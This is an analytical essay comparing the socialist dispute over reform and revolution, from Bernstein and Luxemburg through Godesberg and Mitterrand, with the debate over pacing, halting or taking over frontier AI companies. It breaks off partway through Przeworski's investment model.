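# What the socialist debate over reform and revolution suggests about making AI development safer

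## The socialist dispute and the question it raises for AI companies

Frontier companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many people inside and outside these firms think the work has become dangerous, but they disagree about what to do. Some want the companies to reform step by step while they continue to build models. Others want them to stop, or want someone else to take control of them. The practical question is whether AI companies could become safer without stopping work or being taken over.

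From the 1890s, European socialists fought over a similar question. They disagreed about whether to change capitalism through accumulated reforms or through a break with it, and over the following decades they tried both. Most social democratic parties, which had chosen reform, eventually gave up on abolishing capitalism and settled for regulating it. People who want to change AI companies have only a few years of results from their own field, but they can also learn from more than a century of socialist history, including the careers of reformers who took office inside institutions they distrusted and of revolutionaries who won.

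The AI question became pressing in September 2026, when several heads of frontier companies said within days of each other that development should slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their own models at any time. But competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump all stand in the way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether anyone should let the industry police itself, given that Anthropic, whose chief executive had made the proposal, was also winning the race.

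### Terms

Gradualism, or reformism, is the view that people should change a system by successive partial reforms through its existing institutions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this view of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation instead.

The reform he favours is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. For example, a company would be pacing itself if it held back a finished model until outside assessors had confirmed its safeguards. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that set off the September debate. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes the same distinction. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026)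 reports his view that progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be.

A structural reform is won within the existing system and shifts power in a way that makes further change easier. The French philosopher André Gorz, who developed the idea in the 1960s, called it a "non-reformist reform". A possible AI example is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, including an office, a badge and a laptop. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting these evaluators. This is an ordinary reform if the company can remove them when they become inconvenient. It would become structural if a law gave them the right to stay and to publish what they found, because outsiders would then hold knowledge that only the company holds now.

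Rupture is a deliberate break with existing institutions rather than a gradual change to them. For AI, it means a halt or a takeover.

A halt is a stop to training more capable frontier models, whether by one company, by agreement or by law. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. This would have been a mild rupture, since the companies would have kept their owners, products and most of their research. In 2025 the institute made a much stronger demand, calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

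A company could also halt alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which one firm stops its frontier training runs, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the label SURA for the more absolute position that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop even if others do not. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) expands the acronym as "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

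In this report, "takeover" means a transfer of ownership or control of AI companies to the state, the workers or the public. For example, it would be a takeover if Congress passed a law that bought out OpenAI's investors and put the company under a public board. People writing about AI also often use "takeover" to mean AI systems escaping human control, which this report calls "loss of control".

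These terms are more useful for classifying proposals than people. The online essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2* replies to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had divided the safety community into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race at all. It instead proposes two plans. The first is to stop the race through international coordination, and the second is to make the outcome as good as possible while the race continues. Someone who thinks the first plan is unlikely to succeed can still support it, and someone working on it can be glad that others are working on the second. Socialists were often in the same position, and even Luxemburg, the most famous opponent of reformism, wanted the reforms.

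### Two timelines

Socialist and labour parties founded the Second International, a loose federation of national parties, in Paris on 14 July 1889. The German Social Democratic Party was its strongest member. The dispute over reform reached a crisis in that party in 1899, when Eduard Bernstein published a book defending gradual reform and Rosa Luxemburg attacked his position in the pamphlet *Social Reform or Revolution?* That same year, the French socialist Alexandre Millerand joined a cabinet that socialists did not control, and parties across Europe had to decide whether his appointment was a gain or a betrayal.

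The International collapsed in August 1914, after the German party voted to fund the war. The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 and founded a rival Communist International in 1919. By the end of 1920 the socialist movements of Germany and France had split into reformist and communist parties. After 1945 the reformists governed, alone or in coalition, in much of western Europe, where they built welfare states and regulated markets. In 1959 the German party accepted the market economy in its Godesberg programme.

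In AI, the sequence starts with the pause letter of 22 March 2023. The companies did not pause. That September the first of them began to publish safety policies, which set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published policies, eight of which include conditions under which the company would halt development. Most of these gradualist documents therefore already provide for a halt, though each company judges for itself when the conditions apply.

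*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei's essay followed in September. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed its direction, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown. Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about the value of extra time. A pause in 2023 made little sense to him because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems go wrong.

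The socialist sequence took seventy years, from the founding of the Second International to the Godesberg programme, while the AI sequence has taken less than four. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

### What stands for what

Few writers have compared these two disputes in detail. AI campaigners tend to look to other movements. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, activists draw lessons from the climate movement, and Joseph Miller of the campaign group PauseAI UK draws them from British abolitionism, which overcame an institution deeply rooted in the economy. The pairings in the table below are therefore an interpretation, and the companies and campaigners have not claimed them.

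| Socialist dispute | AI dispute | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | The AI race: competition between companies and between countries to build more capable models | Fair. Competition punishes whoever slows first, but the race has far fewer competitors |
| Socialist party | AI safety movement | Poor. The parties had mass memberships and voters |
| Socialist minister in a cabinet the party did not control | Safety staff in a frontier company | Fair. Both share responsibility for decisions that others can make over their heads |
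| Social reforms, such as a shorter working day | Safety policies, evaluations, safety laws | Uncertain. A partial safeguard may be worth little |
| Revolution | Halt or takeover | Poor for a halt, better for a takeover |

Socialists and AI safety advocates differ most in their aims. Socialists sought to replace a system they thought unjust, while most safety advocates want the technology but want companies to build it differently. Even the signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that they were not asking for a pause on AI in general, and they hoped for "a flourishing future with AI". A socialist who stopped trying to abolish capitalism had given up the goal, but a safety advocate who stops calling for a halt may have given up only one means of reaching it. Socialists accused each other of betrayal for decades, but making that charge against a safety advocate requires a different argument.

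The difference in aims also affects what a reform is worth. A ten-hour day was better than a twelve-hour day, whatever happened next. But if the danger is a single catastrophe from a badly aligned system, safeguards against most of the ways it could happen might save everyone or only delay the disaster. People who worry mainly about smaller, more frequent harms can value partial gains as the socialists did.

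The party and the movement differ in size and method. German social democrats won about a third of the national vote in 1912. The safety movement has mostly played what Transformer calls an "inside game", with supporters in company research teams, government posts and think tanks. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, has said her group's street protests are often very small. Party members could vote against a leader who made a bad bargain, but no comparable body of members can hold a company's safety team to account.

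The closest AI equivalent of a socialist revolution is a takeover of AI companies, because the revolutionaries meant to change who owned the factories and then keep them running. A halt to AI development does roughly the reverse, since it stops the work and leaves ownership unchanged. It has as much in common with a strike as with a revolution. Evidence about revolutions therefore bears more directly on takeovers than on halts.

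### Testing the analogy

People in the AI debate already often argue by analogy. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, December 2026) disputes Alexander's analogies for supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction. Such analogies make a moral judgement vivid, but an opponent can usually find another that supports the opposite judgement.

An analogy can serve as evidence if it meets three conditions. It must identify a mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that produced the result in the first case. That mechanism must also be present in the second case. And the analogy must lead to a prediction that could turn out false.

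In 1863, twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a law to limit children's work because they did not think manufacturers could end the abuses by agreement among themselves. Marx cited the petition in *Capital*. A firm that restrains itself alone loses business to firms that do not. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from employees at AI companies, describes the same problem as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This suggests a prediction that companies will sustain restraint only where something also binds their rivals. A company that slowed alone for a long time, despite real harm to its business, would be evidence against that prediction.

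The general strike applies less well to AI companies. Many socialists thought it was their strongest weapon, and it works because production stops when the workers do. But Amodei says AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so a walkout by researchers might disrupt the work much less than a miners' strike disrupted mining. The history of strikes is a weak guide to such a walkout unless the company cannot replace the people who leave.

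Four predictions from the socialist record are specific enough to check against AI companies.

1. Reforms erode unless they shift power. Whoever grants a reform and keeps the power to withdraw it can do so when it becomes expensive. Voluntary safety commitments should then weaken sooner than those that outsiders can enforce. The prediction fails if voluntary commitments survive a period in which keeping them costs a company its lead.

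2. Insiders adapt to their institution. People who join in order to change an organisation come to depend on it for information, standing and income, and they start to see its problems as their own. Safety staff who stay for years should come to defend decisions they would have opposed when they arrived. If long-serving staff block releases, or resign over them, as readily as newcomers do, the prediction is wrong.

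3. Outside threats win concessions. Those in charge offer moderates more when they fear something worse from radicals. Companies and governments should therefore accept more regulation when demands for a halt are loud. Concessions that came in quiet periods would count against this, and so would protests that made officials less willing to deal with anyone.

4. Costs that fall before the benefits defeat a break. The loss people bear between leaving one system and gaining from the next is the transition cost, and supporters may desert during that interval even if they would have been better off at the end of it. A halt would delay medicines and destroy revenue at once, while its main benefit would be a disaster that never happened. A halt that kept its support through a long and costly first stretch would refute the prediction.

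## Bernstein, Luxemburg and Lenin on reform and revolution

Socialists in the 1890s disagreed about reform because they disagreed about where capitalism was heading. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had argued that it would destroy itself. In their account, competition forces each capitalist to replace workers with machines, but profit comes only from labour, so the rate of profit falls. Crises of overproduction get worse. Large firms absorb small ones and the middle class joins the working class, until a majority without property takes power from a few very rich capitalists. A party that believed this needed to be large and ready when the collapse came, but it did not need a detailed plan for abolishing capitalism.

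Eduard Bernstein defended this theory for years before he questioned it. He edited the German Social Democrats' newspaper from exile while Bismarck's government banned the party at home, and he was a trusted friend of Engels. But in early 1897, while lecturing in London on what Marx really taught, he realised that he had been adjusting Marx to fit the facts. He wrote afterwards to August Bebel, the party's leader, that "it is idle to attempt to reconcile the irreconcilable".

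### Bernstein's case for gradualism

Marx's followers expected property to collect in ever fewer hands. Bernstein argued in *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899) that they had confused the concentration of businesses with the concentration of ownership. A company can merge a dozen mills and still belong to thousands of people. The English Sewing Thread Trust looked like a textbook monopoly, but it had 12,300 shareholders, and Thomas Lipton's grocery company had 74,262.

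Tax returns supported the same conclusion. In Prussia, the largest German state, 44,407 people had incomes above 1,000 thaler in 1854. By 1897–98, 347,328 people had incomes above 3,000 marks, the same sum in the new currency. The population doubled while this group grew more than sevenfold, according to Bernstein's *Evolutionary Socialism*, the English edition of the book.

Small firms were surviving too. Between 1882 and 1895 the German population grew by 13.5 per cent, while employment grew by 24 per cent in firms of up to five people, 67 per cent in firms of six to ten, and 82 per cent in firms of eleven to fifty. Employment in larger firms grew fastest, by 89 per cent, but Bernstein thought these firms were mostly growing alongside the smaller ones without absorbing them. Bakers kept their customers because their shops were nearby, and mass production created new work for small repair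 shops and finishers.

Boudin (1907), one of Bernstein's critics, suspected these statistics in *The Theoretical System of Karl Marx* because he thought it very unlikely that the middle class would grow while capital concentrated. Bernstein conceded that Prussia had changed its method of assessing incomes after 1854. He later added figures collected under a single method, and they still supported him. The number of incomes above £150 rose by about three quarters between 1892 and 1907, while the population grew by about a fifth.

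The evidence on firms was weaker. By Bernstein's count, large firms employed 28 per cent of Prussia's industrial workers in 1882 and 38 per cent in 1895, so small firms' share of workers was falling even as they grew. A count of shareholders also doesn't show who runs a company, because control could become more concentrated while ownership spread. In 1910 the Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding argued that a workers' government could control the most important parts of large industry by seizing six Berlin banks, as Workers' Liberty's *Luxemburg, economics, crises, and the national question* (2019) recounts.

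Bernstein was more tentative about crises. He suggested that a larger world market, faster news and transport, richer countries, flexible credit and cartels (agreements between firms to limit competition) might absorb local shocks. General crises like the earlier ones therefore seemed unlikely to him, "at least for some time". One industry could still produce too much, but it would drag down the others only if it bought a great deal from them or if its troubles paralysed credit.

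If capitalism was not about to collapse, socialists needed another way to change it, and Bernstein thought democracy supplied one. He expected reforms to build on one another under democracy. Once workers could vote, politicians needed their support, and the laws they won gave them schooling, legal unions and experience in local government. They could then demand and manage more. He compared universal suffrage to a magnet that gradually draws the other parts of democracy towards it.

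Bernstein's main example was England, where urban workers gained the vote in 1867. State spending on elementary schools rose from 15 million marks in 1872 to 127 million in 1896, and income tax revenue nearly tripled between 1866 and 1898. He also expected democratic gains to last, because a majority that might soon be a minority has reason not to oppress one. He saw "no backsliding" on social legislation where democracy was established.

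Bernstein accepted revolution in some cases. He thought force worked faster when a privileged minority blocked reform, while legislation was better at building lasting institutions. Once the minority's privileges were no longer a serious obstacle, he saw little need for revolution. He warned that if workers seized power before they had strong organisations and practice in governing themselves, the result would be a "dictatorship of club orators and writers".

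This reasoning lay behind Bernstein's most notorious statement, published in January 1898, that the final goal of socialism "is nothing to me, the movement is everything". Many comrades took this to mean that he had given up on socialism. Bernstein replied that he was indifferent only to the form of the final arrangement, which he thought nobody could foresee. He still held to socialist principles and thought a party could carry them out directly. In his view, a good factory law was a piece of socialism already achieved, whatever happened later.

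Bernstein also argued on practical grounds against tying socialism to a prediction of decline. He pointed out that if victory depended on the number of capitalists shrinking, socialists ought to help the rich absorb everyone else, or at least not prevent it, yet in practice they often did the opposite.

### Luxemburg's reply

Rosa Luxemburg, who came from Russian Poland and was in her twenties, answered Bernstein in two series of newspaper articles in 1898 and 1899. She revised them in 1908, adding two crises that had broken out since he wrote. Bernstein accused her of wanting the party to obstruct reforms so that capitalism would fall sooner. But she opens *Reform or Revolution* by asking whether social democrats can be against reforms, and answers "Certainly not". She saw the daily fight for better conditions and democratic institutions as the party's only means of reaching its goal, and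 she objected to making that means into the goal.

Luxemburg's economic argument was that the mechanisms Bernstein thought stabilised capitalism made it less stable. She began with credit, which enlarges the boom by letting manufacturers expand far beyond what the market can buy and speculate with other people's money. It then deepens the crash, because lenders withdraw at the first sign of trouble, just when firms most need to borrow.

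Luxemburg thought cartels failed for a different reason. A cartel raises profits in one industry at the expense of others, so cartels stop working once every industry forms them. Cartels also kept prices high at home and sold their surplus cheaply abroad, which increased competition between countries and encouraged tariff wars. She expected that once markets became scarce enough, members would desert and the cartels would burst "like soap bubbles". She thought the surviving small firms pioneered new industries until large companies moved in and drove them out of business, after which other small firms appeared elsewhere.

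Bernstein answered Luxemburg's argument about credit in his book. He pointed out that Marx had attributed a dual character to credit, while Luxemburg described only its destructive side, and he said her sentences would be just as true if reversed. He had a point, since credit can carry a sound firm through a bad month as well as finance a reckless one. But Luxemburg's 1908 edition contains a better test, the crisis of 1907–08. She observed that it was most violent in the countries with the most developed credit, communications and trusts, although Bernstein's theory implied that it should have been mild there.

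Luxemburg then turned to his claim that gains accumulate. She wrote that trade unions perform "a sort of labour of Sisyphus". Ruined shopkeepers and artisans kept joining the labour market and pulling wages down, while rising productivity shrank the workers' share of what they produced. Unions could resist both pressures, and she called their work indispensable. But the pressures were constant, so unions had to win the same gains again and again.

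Luxemburg saw a related problem in cooperatives. Workers who owned a factory still had to compete with ordinary firms, so they had to impose on themselves the hours and pace that a capitalist would have imposed. Most of these factories either turned into ordinary businesses or dissolved. The exceptions had guaranteed customers, usually a consumers' cooperative, which limited them largely to food and other everyday goods. Her reasoning applies to any organisation that enters a competitive market to behave better than its rivals.

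Luxemburg also did not think democracy would keep advancing. Capitalism had flourished under absolute monarchs as well as in republics, and by the 1890s the German middle classes feared the workers more than they wanted liberty. Bernstein thought she was mistaking temporary setbacks for a trend. But one of his footnotes mentions Saxony, whose rulers had recently replaced a fairly democratic franchise with one weighted by wealth. He could reply that Saxony had never been an established democracy, but the German Empire, where he proposed to rely on reform, wasn't one either.

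Luxemburg's best-known conclusion is that people who choose legal reform in place of revolution have chosen "a different goal", a milder capitalism, rather than a calmer and slower road to the same place. She reasoned that laws operate within a social order that an earlier revolution established. Feudal lords had held their privileges by law, so a legislature could repeal them piece by piece. But no law obliges workers to sell their labour to capitalists. They do it because they own nothing else, and a parliament cannot repeal that in the same way.

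This is Luxemburg's deepest disagreement with Bernstein, and it does not depend on her forecasts about credit or cartels. It assumes that reforms leave ownership unchanged, but a parliament can nationalise an industry or tax away large fortunes, and can do either in stages. Luxemburg would have replied that the owners would never accept this.

### Kautsky's middle position

Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, had drafted its 1891 programme with Bernstein. Its theoretical part predicted the end of capitalism, and its practical part listed demands such as an eight-hour day. Kautsky wanted to keep both parts. In *The Road to Power* (1909) he called the party revolutionary but said it did not make revolutions. He expected capitalism to create a working-class majority by itself. The party should organise that majority, he thought, win elections and stay out of coalitions that would make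 it responsible for someone else's government.

He also refused to say much about the revolution. In an extract in Kingston University's *Critical assessments*, he describes it as a process that might take a decade of hard battles and says socialists should not write recipes for the kitchens of the future.

This was close to Engels's strategy. Henry Tudor, Bernstein's translator, explains that Engels wanted the party to obey the law and win votes, particularly in districts that supplied army recruits. He expected the authorities to attempt a coup when socialists came close to a majority. The party would then lead a popular rising to defend the constitution, and the soldiers might refuse to fire.

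Kautsky's position held the party together for twenty years. It gave radicals the programme and moderates the daily work, and party congresses could condemn Bernstein's ideas without expelling him. Ignaz Auer, the party secretary, told Bernstein privately that one simply did what he proposed, without talking about it or passing resolutions to do it.

The weakness was that almost nothing the party did prepared it for a revolution. It ran election campaigns, newspapers, insurance funds and choirs, and its leaders would have to risk all of these in a confrontation with the state. Kautsky's theory also included no way to recognise when the moment for revolution had come.

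### Lenin's party of professionals

Bernstein's method was hardly available in Russia, which had no national parliament until 1906 and whose police arrested strike organisers. Some Russian socialists still wanted to focus on wages and working conditions and leave politics until later. Vladimir Lenin wrote *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) against them, treating their position as a Russian version of Bernstein's.

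Lenin argued that workers fighting their employers would, by themselves, get only as far as trade unionism. They would learn to bargain over wages and demand particular laws, but they would not learn from this how the whole system worked or that they could replace it. Socialist theory had to reach them from outside, an idea he took from Kautsky. He therefore wanted a compact organisation of professional revolutionaries, trained to evade the police, with a national newspaper to connect its scattered local groups.

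Luxemburg shared Lenin's goal, but in 1904 she objected that giving the centre so much power would stifle the movement, because workers learn by acting and making their own mistakes. Both thought that daily struggles could fall short of the goal. She trusted mass action to radicalise people, while he relied on an organisation that would hold to the goal when most people did not.

### War and the permanent split

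The Second International's congresses had promised that socialists would do all they could to prevent a European war. On 3 August 1914 the German party's parliamentary deputies voted privately, 78 to 14, to support war credits, the borrowing that would pay for the war. The next day the minority followed party discipline and the deputies backed the credits as a bloc. Hugo Haase, who had opposed the credits, read out the party's statement of support.

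The deputies thought they had strong reasons. Russia had mobilised, and German socialists had always regarded the tsar as the worst enemy of their cause. The unions had already decided not to strike. Many deputies also expected the government to dissolve the party if they refused, and believed their voters wanted to defend the country. The party now had about a million members and far more to lose than when it was persecuted in the 1880s.

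Luxemburg and Lenin both saw the vote as proof of what she had argued for years. In *Left-Wing Communism* (1920), Lenin wrote that opportunism, his word for reformism, had in 1914 "definitely sided with the bourgeoisie". But a socialist's view on reform in 1899 was a poor guide to what that person would do when war came. Bernstein voted for the credits, then turned against the war within a year. In 1917 he, Kautsky and Luxemburg's group all belonged to the same breakaway party, the Independent Social Democrats. Alexander Parvus, one of Bernstein's fiercest critics in 1898, supported the German war effort.

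After the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, socialists elsewhere had a successful revolution to copy. In Germany, a revolution in November 1918 brought the Social Democrats into government. In January 1919 their government used right-wing volunteer troops against a rising in Berlin that the Socialist Party of Great Britain's *Rosa Luxemburg on Socialism* (2019) calls hopeless. The troops murdered Luxemburg. Her followers held the Social Democrats responsible for her death, and their dispute was no longer only about strategy.

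Some German and British communists who admired Lenin were now more radical than he was. They refused to work in unions with conservative leaders, stand for parliament or make any compromise. Lenin wrote *Left-Wing Communism* against them in April and May 1920, and the organisers of that summer's congress of the Communist International gave every delegate a copy.

Lenin gave practical reasons for working inside hostile institutions. Revolutionaries had to work wherever the workers were, and millions of workers were in conservative unions. If communists left, those workers would hear only from leaders the communists opposed. Parliament still mattered while most workers believed in it, even if it was historically obsolete, and a communist deputy could use the platform to change their minds. The Bolsheviks had themselves sat in the tsar's parliament. On compromise, Lenin distinguished between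 handing over money to armed robbers and joining them for a share.

Unlike Bernstein, Lenin wanted communists to enter unions and parliaments under orders from a party outside those institutions, in order to expose the people in charge and eventually replace them. Without that discipline, he expected the institutions to change the communists who joined them. He had a low opinion of socialist ministers such as Millerand, who had taken office as an individual.

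The same congress adopted 21 conditions for any party that wanted to join the International. These parties had to remove reformists and waverers from responsible posts, build a secret organisation alongside the legal one, obey the International's decisions and call themselves communist. They also had to purge their membership periodically and expel anyone who rejected the conditions. One clause named Kautsky among the people the International would not tolerate.

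Reformists and revolutionaries had stayed in one party for two decades, but the conditions for joining Lenin's International forbade communists to share a party with reformists, although Lenin had told them to share unions. In October 1920 the Independent Social Democrats voted by about three to two to accept the conditions, and split. The French socialists voted to join in December by roughly three to one and also split.

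### The record by 1920

Bernstein was right that capitalism was not close to economic collapse. The crises of 1900 and 1907 were serious, but production recovered from both, and the middle class did not disappear. He was too optimistic about politics, because he applied a method suited to England to a country where the emperor appointed the government. Despite decades of socialist electoral success, Prussia kept voting rules that favoured the rich until the revolution of November 1918 removed them. The revolution also gave German women the vote and workers the eight-hour day. By Bernstein's own test, revolution made sense in Germany, since a privileged minority was still blocking reform.

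Luxemburg judged German politics better than Bernstein did. She saw that militarism was growing and that many liberals would abandon democracy when workers threatened to benefit from it. The American socialist group Workers' Voice thinks that the First World War and the Russian Revolution partly vindicated her against Bernstein. The war did refute his confidence in peaceful progress, but it did not confirm her economics, because governments started it and no general crash like the one she described came first. The Russian Revolution is hard to use as evidence for either of them, because it succeeded in a country with little of the advanced capitalism that Marx thought necessary and almost none of the democracy that Bernstein thought made revolution pointless.

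Kautsky was wrong to think that a party could keep a revolutionary aim in reserve while its daily work gave it every reason to avoid a revolution. But in 1918, after Lenin's government dissolved an elected assembly in which the Bolsheviks were outnumbered, he correctly warned that a minority governing without elections would have to rely on force. Luxemburg, who welcomed the Bolshevik revolution, made a similar criticism from prison.

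By the end of 1920, Lenin had shown that a disciplined party could take and hold a state. He had expected workers in richer countries to follow, but their risings in Berlin, Munich and Budapest had failed. After civil war, blockade and the Bolsheviks' own policies, Russian industry was producing a small fraction of its pre-war output. The party ruled in the workers' name, but they could not vote it out. Bernstein had warned that a dictatorship of the proletariat could become a dictatorship of orators and writers, and this was close to what had happened.

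### Four propositions

Without the Marxist economics, the dispute is about four claims that could apply to any system, whether a state, an industry or a single company.

1. *The system corrects its own worst faults as it develops.* Bernstein thought capitalism was learning to manage its crises, while Luxemburg thought each remedy stored up a larger one. A run of quiet years cannot settle this, because both expected quiet years. A better test is whether shocks are mildest where the supposed remedies are most advanced.

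2. *Partial gains accumulate.* For Bernstein, each reform left workers better able to win the next. For Luxemburg, the pressures that had made it necessary kept wearing it away. The answer may differ from one reform to another, depending on whether it gives its beneficiaries a power that they can use later.

3. *People can work through existing institutions for years and still be willing to break with them.* Kautsky relied on this. Lenin thought it possible only under the discipline of an outside organisation, and Bernstein did not think the break was necessary. Statements of principle are poor evidence either way. What people do when the institution asks them to support something they had promised to oppose is much better evidence.

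4. *Those who break a system can build a better one and answer to the people they acted for.* Lenin believed that a disciplined party could do this. Luxemburg believed it only if the mass of people took part and stayed free to criticise, and Bernstein doubted it wherever they had little practice in governing themselves. To judge a proposed rupture by this standard, one would ask who would hold power on the day after it and who could remove them.

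## Why social democrats moved from abolishing capitalism to regulating it

The reformist parties that emerged from the splits of 1920 were still officially committed to abolishing capitalism, but by the end of the century almost none were. Several dropped the goal in documents that their members debated and voted on, so their reasons are easy to find.

### From Clause IV to Godesberg

In 1918 the British Labour Party adopted Clause IV of its constitution, which promised workers the full fruits of their industry on the basis of "the common ownership of the means of production". The clause set no timetable and named no industries, but the Labour government of 1945 acted on the idea by nationalising coal, gas, electricity, the railways and the Bank of England. It also set up the National Health Service. Lewis (2026) argues in *Re-Reading Crosland for a New World* that the government had few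 new ideas left by 1949. Labour lost the elections of 1951 and 1955.

Anthony Crosland, a Labour politician, gave the party's right wing a new theory. At 21 he had told a friend that he was revising Marxism and would emerge as the modern Bernstein. His book *The Future of Socialism* (1956), which Principus summarizes in *Anthony Crosland*, begins with Bernstein's question of whether capitalism had changed so much that the old plan no longer applied.

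Crosland thought the owners of industry had lost power to governments, unions and managers. Governments now managed employment and the distribution of income through taxes and spending. Public managers ran the basic industries. Full employment strengthened the unions, because a worker who lost one job could find another. In private firms, salaried managers made the decisions that owners used to make, and they cared more about the firm's strength and their own reputations than about dividends. After tax, dividends were only about 3 per cent of personal incomes.

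Crosland went further than Bernstein on ownership. Marx had blamed private owners for workers' lack of control over their work, but Crosland blamed the size of modern industry. He argued that someone other than the mass of workers has to make the decisions in any large enterprise, whether shareholders or the state own it. The Soviet Union had state ownership and great inequality, while Sweden, which he admired, had reduced inequality and left most firms private. He concluded that equality was the aim and public ownership only one means to it, so socialists should justify each nationalisation by what it would achieve.

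Crosland expected the gains to last. He predicted that voters would punish any government that seriously tampered with the welfare state, and that politicians would know this and leave it alone. The World Socialist Movement's *Mr. Crosland abolishes capitalism—and socialism* quotes his view that Britain would "probably maintain full employment" even under the Conservatives.

The German Social Democrats reached similar conclusions three years later. In November 1959 a special congress at Bad Godesberg adopted a new programme by 324 votes to 16. *Time* magazine reported that week that the party had lost three national elections to Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democrats, by a wider margin each time.

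The Godesberg Programme (SPD, 1959) supported free markets wherever competition was real, under the formula "as much competition as possible – as much planning as necessary". It promised to protect private ownership as long as this did not hinder social justice. But the party still distrusted big business. It saw the central problem as "economic power, rather than ownership", and warned that economic power becomes political power. It wanted controls on investment, public firms to compete with private ones, and a say for workers in running all large enterprises. It reserved public ownership for cases where other forms of control would fail.

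Critics to the party's left saw a larger break. An essay in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Neither Capitalism nor Socialism* argues that the Germans had cut every connection between socialism and progress towards social ownership, a connection earlier reformists would have considered elementary. Bernstein had wanted to move gradually towards a different economy. The Godesberg delegates still spoke of a new economic order, but one in which most owners could keep their firms.

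Labour took much longer to change its constitution. Hugh Gaitskell, its leader, tried to rewrite Clause IV after losing the 1959 election, but the unions stopped him. Tony Blair succeeded in 1995, after Labour had lost four elections in a row. The new clause commits the party to an economy that combines "the enterprise of the market and the rigour of competition" with partnership and cooperation.

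Lewis says this was arguably the culmination of what Crosland's side had wanted. But Crosland had set ownership aside so that Labour could pursue equality through taxes and public services, and Blair's circle feared that higher taxes would drive away middle-class voters. Once a party has decided that its old aim was only a means, a later leader can treat the new aim the same way.

### The French reversal

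In May 1981 French voters elected François Mitterrand, a Socialist who had promised a break with capitalism, and in June they gave his party a majority in parliament. His government nationalised five large industrial groups and most of the banks. It raised the minimum wage by 10 per cent, added a fifth week of paid holiday, cut the working week to 39 hours and lowered the pension age to 60.

The government hoped higher wages and public spending would make the economy grow. But France's trading partners were in recession and keeping interest rates high to bring down inflation. French consumers spent much of the extra money on imports, the trade deficit widened, and investors sold francs. The government devalued the currency in October 1981 and again in June 1982, when it also froze wages and prices.

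By March 1983 Mitterrand had to decide whether to keep France in the European Monetary System, which tied the franc to the German mark. If he left, he would continue his policies behind import controls. Staying meant devaluing the franc a third time and cutting spending. He hesitated for several days and stayed. His government then raised taxes, imposed a compulsory loan to the state and limited the money people could take on foreign holidays.

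The trade deficit and the fixed exchange rate did most of the damage, and a government without socialist aims would have faced them too after the same burst of spending. The episode therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that no country can abandon capitalism on its own. From 1986, governments sold the nationalised groups and banks, and by the end of the 1990s most were in private hands. But the fifth week of holiday survives, and the pension age stayed at 60 until a reform in 2010.

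### Votes and investment

The political scientist Adam Przeworski lived in Chile during the first year of Salvador Allende's presidency, when Chileans argued daily about whether they could reach socialism democratically. He told Klemperer (2023), in *The fate of social democracy*, that many on the left regarded social democrats as fools or traitors. He wanted to find out what choices social democrats had actually faced.

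*Social Democracy as a Historical Phenomenon* (Przeworski, 1980) describes three choices a socialist movement faces: whether to work through existing political institutions, whether to seek support beyond the working class, and whether to pursue immediate reforms. These choices turned out to depend on each other. A party that decides to compete in elections may find that this has already settled the other two choices.

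Social democrats moved from abolishing capitalism to regulating it because they could not win elections with workers' votes alone. Marx had expected industrial workers to become the majority, but they never did, with the possible brief exception of Belgium in 1912, according to de Kadt (1989), in a review of Przeworski's *Capitalism and Social Democracy*. Socialist parties therefore sought votes from clerks, shopkeepers, students and pensioners too. They offered policies that these groups and workers both wanted as individuals, which did not usually include abolishing private ownership.

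Przeworski thought this search for allies also lost the parties some of their support among workers. When a socialist party appeals to people as citizens or members of the nation, workers become less likely to think of themselves as a class and to vote as one. He concluded that socialists could not win a mandate for socialism as a workers' party and had not won one by appealing to the whole people.

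Germany fits this only in part. The Social Democrats' vote rose from 32 per cent in 1957 to 46 per cent in 1972, so after Godesberg they attracted far more voters than they drove away. But to govern they still needed the liberal Free Democrats, who would never have voted for socialism. Manow (2009) describes this as typical, since the left very rarely won a majority alone and almost always needed partners to build a welfare state.

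A socialist party that does win office still cannot decide how much private firms invest. Przeworski sets out the consequences in *Material Interests, Class Compromise, and the Transition to Socialism* (1980), using a simple model in which all investment comes out of profits:

growth rate = s × P / K

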